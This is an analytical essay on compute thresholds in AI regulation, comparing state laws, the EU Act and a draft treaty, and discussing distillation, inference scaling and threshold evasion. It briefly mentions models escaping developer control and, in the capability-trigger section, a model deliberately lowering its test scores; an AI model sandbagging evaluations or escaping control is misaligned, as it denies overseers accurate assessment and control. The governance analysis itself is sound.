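According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Illinois's law defines the catastrophic risks it covers as those in which a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control. But nobody has shown how much compute a model needs to do any of these things.

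An arbitrary threshold does little harm if a developer that crosses it only has to write reports. It is much harder to defend as a guarantee that everything below it is safe. Critch and Krueger want to separate four classes of activity. The laws give regulators a workable place to begin outside oversight, but they don't identify any class that is obviously safe.

### A much lower limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits that would stop developers from training large models at all. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would set these rules:

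- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from inspectors and may use only approved methods.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, must keep it in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, they could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily, but would find it impractical to reach the banned level.

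Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, or knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They chose a limit of 10^24 because they expect models below it to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, with some room for better algorithms. That limit was already slightly below the compute used to train leading open models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

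Heim and Koessler recommend that stricter rules have higher thresholds, other things being equal. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would ban runs a hundred times smaller than those New York will only ask companies to report. The two positions follow from different views of the stakes. Setting a threshold too low deprives society of useful models, but Scher and colleagues think setting it too high could lead to human extinction.

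Other proposed limits differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites one suggestion of 10^24 FLOP and another of 10^25, while *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a ban above 10^27. Cohen and his co-authors would also need a threshold of this kind to enforce their proposed ban on long-term planning agents.

### How a threshold ages

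Even a perfectly chosen number would go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

*t* = ln 10 / ln *f* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
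| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold rate in their estimate of AI's effect on AI research, and also cited a tenfold estimate. The sixfold rate is an intermediate assumption, and the sixtyfold rate is an extreme one. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that only a few papers had measured such rates and that researchers did not agree on which kind of performance to hold fixed.

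The rate also depends on who is training the model. A developer trying to match an existing model can train on that model's outputs, a method called *distillation*, and so needs much less compute. The first developer to reach a new ability has no such model to copy. A regulator should therefore expect a faster rate when estimating how soon small groups could match today's leaders than when estimating how soon the leaders could reach new abilities.

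Cheaper chips let even more people afford to train a system with the same ability. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the threefold rate, this would cut the cost of a fixed ability by a factor of about 4.2 each year. An ability that cost $70 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1 million three years later.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because developers use more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them will have passed 10^26. The same threshold can therefore become too strict and too lax at once. Regulators may spend their time on large models that they already understand, while a small model gains an ability that only large ones had when the law passed.

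Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms brings in many small developers, but raising it to focus on a few companies means ignoring abilities that would once have worried regulators. Heim and Koessler think a higher threshold could still be right if regulators learn that the models it leaves out are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself. The EU lets its Commission change the threshold as technology improves, so an update at least doesn't require a new law.

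*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also expects progress in hardware and software to erode many controls on compute. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Without this restriction, at the threefold rate, their cap would allow models as capable as today's 10^26-FLOP models in about four years. But inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a large data centre, which they can locate by its power use.

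### Compute spent after the main training run

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in *pre-training*, the large initial run. Later training typically used about 1 per cent as much, and people repeat it so often that regulators would struggle to track it. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP might perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above the state thresholds, even though its measured compute had hardly changed.

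Reinforcement learning makes it riskier to count only pre-training compute. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a regulator who counts only pre-training sees half the total. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes by the developer. A guiding passage of the EU Act also includes the compute used to produce artificial training data. Counting everything closes the gap, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may not add the same ability as one used for pre-training.

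Distillation is a larger gap. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a developer who uses a large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as capable but stays below 10^25 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* proposes adding the large model's compute to the small model's total. This works if the regulator can find out which model produced the small model's training data. Otherwise the regulator has to test the small model, as the EU Act allows.

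A developer can also use more compute each time a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. If language models behaved like Jones's Hex programs, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using about 15 times as much compute per answer.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this kind of scaling could make the whole approach unworkable. But it also says that a model at GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its usual running compute until researchers found out how to apply it. Regulators could try to add running compute to the total, but the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model.

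*Keep the Future Human* suggests a separate cap of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system, which is the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. By Carlsmith's estimate, that is also enough hardware to match 100,000 human brains, given the right software. The cap therefore matters mainly if such software ever exists, and even then it would be generous.

### Capability and company size as triggers

Regulators could avoid most of these problems by basing their decisions on what a model can do. A test can detect a dangerous ability whether the developer used 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP, and whether the ability came from pre-training or distillation. But Heim and Koessler point out that tests come late and cost a lot, that outsiders find them hard to check, and that a developer or a model can deliberately lower the scores.

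A trigger based on the developer's size can apply much earlier, and better algorithms don't weaken it. It also suits risks that come from a company's activities as a whole. Hooker notes that harm often comes from several models and tools working together, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that counts compute model by model could miss such a combination, but one that oversees the whole company has some chance of finding it.

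| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Can apply before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, whoever plans them | Efficient or distilled models, and small models that run for a long time | Yes |
| Tested capability | Dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Abilities that the tests don't bring out, and harm during training | Only through tests of earlier or smaller models |
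| Developer's size | Everything a large company does, including internal use | Small groups, new companies and thieves | Yes |

California and New York define large developers by both compute and revenue, which spares small companies but leaves a gap. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and avoid the duties for large developers. It would have to report serious incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. Spending on research and computing would be a better measure than revenue of such a company's ability to build something dangerous.

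Regulators would do better to combine the triggers, using compute or spending to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide what those developers must do next. To act before a dangerous system exists, they would also need tests during training and a safety margin. This arrangement would still miss a small group that built something dangerous with little compute or money, because that group would not have to run any tests.

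### Stopping just short

Critch and Krueger warn that developers may gather just below a published limit, as drivers tend to drive at or near the speed limit. Something similar happened with chip exports. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the full processing power of the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It also made a similar version of the H100, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

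A year later, the United States changed the rules to cover both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025, the United States began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. Each time, Nvidia had designed its chips to fall just within the limit by giving up whatever its customers would miss least.

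A limit on training compute is harder to get around in this way, because a developer who cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. But at the threefold rate of progress, a developer who stops just short of the limit, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, loses only about five weeks of improvement in algorithms. Hooker describes how a developer could avoid the old US limit on biological models even more easily, by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data so that the much higher general limit applied.

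The number of developers who train just below a limit probably depends on the consequences of crossing it. A company that spends $70 million or more on a training run is unlikely to weaken its model just to avoid writing reports. But under the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, anyone who wanted the best legal model would train with almost exactly 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would at least see this happening, because they would monitor every run of 10^22 FLOP or more.

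Critch and Krueger advise regulators to expect this behaviour when they set the limit. Suppose a regulator learned that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training with present algorithms and no later improvements. Later training might have the same effect as using 20 times as much compute, and algorithms might become three times as efficient before the regulator's next yearly review. The limit would then have to be 60 times lower, at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is close to Scher and colleagues' cap, so their number is less extreme than it first appears. But the 10^26 figure is invented, and starting from 10^28 would give a limit a hundred times higher.

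### Publishing what is enough

Critch and Krueger also warn that research on which capacities are necessary or sufficient for prepotence could encourage malicious people to acquire those capacities. A complete list would be close to a recipe, but a hostile government would learn only how many chips to buy from a number alone, such as 10^27 FLOP.

The number alone could do harm if people believed it, even if it were wrong. A government that thought its rival needed only one more data centre to build an unstoppable system might hurry to build its own.

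Hooker wants governments to say which risks they are worried about and to base thresholds on scientific evidence, so that citizens can judge how their government spends its limited resources and scientists can check whether the thresholds work. Mistakes can last because policies are hard to change once they exist. She thinks the US choice of 10^26 probably influenced the European debate, although neither government had justified its number.

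Keeping a limit secret makes it less reliable, because outside critics often find the mistakes in reassuring calculations. A careful developer might also cross a secret limit by accident.

Regulators can explain a limit without publishing all the evidence behind it. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would see the training code and data but could not take data away from the facility. A regulator could likewise publish the limit, the harm it is meant to prevent and the size of the safety margin, and show the details of how to combine the ingredients only to reviewers who don't work for the developer. The public would then have to trust those reviewers on the most sensitive part of the argument. Withholding those details would conceal very little at present, because nobody has a reliable list of what is enough to build a prepotent system. Governments therefore have little excuse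 for not explaining the numbers they already use.
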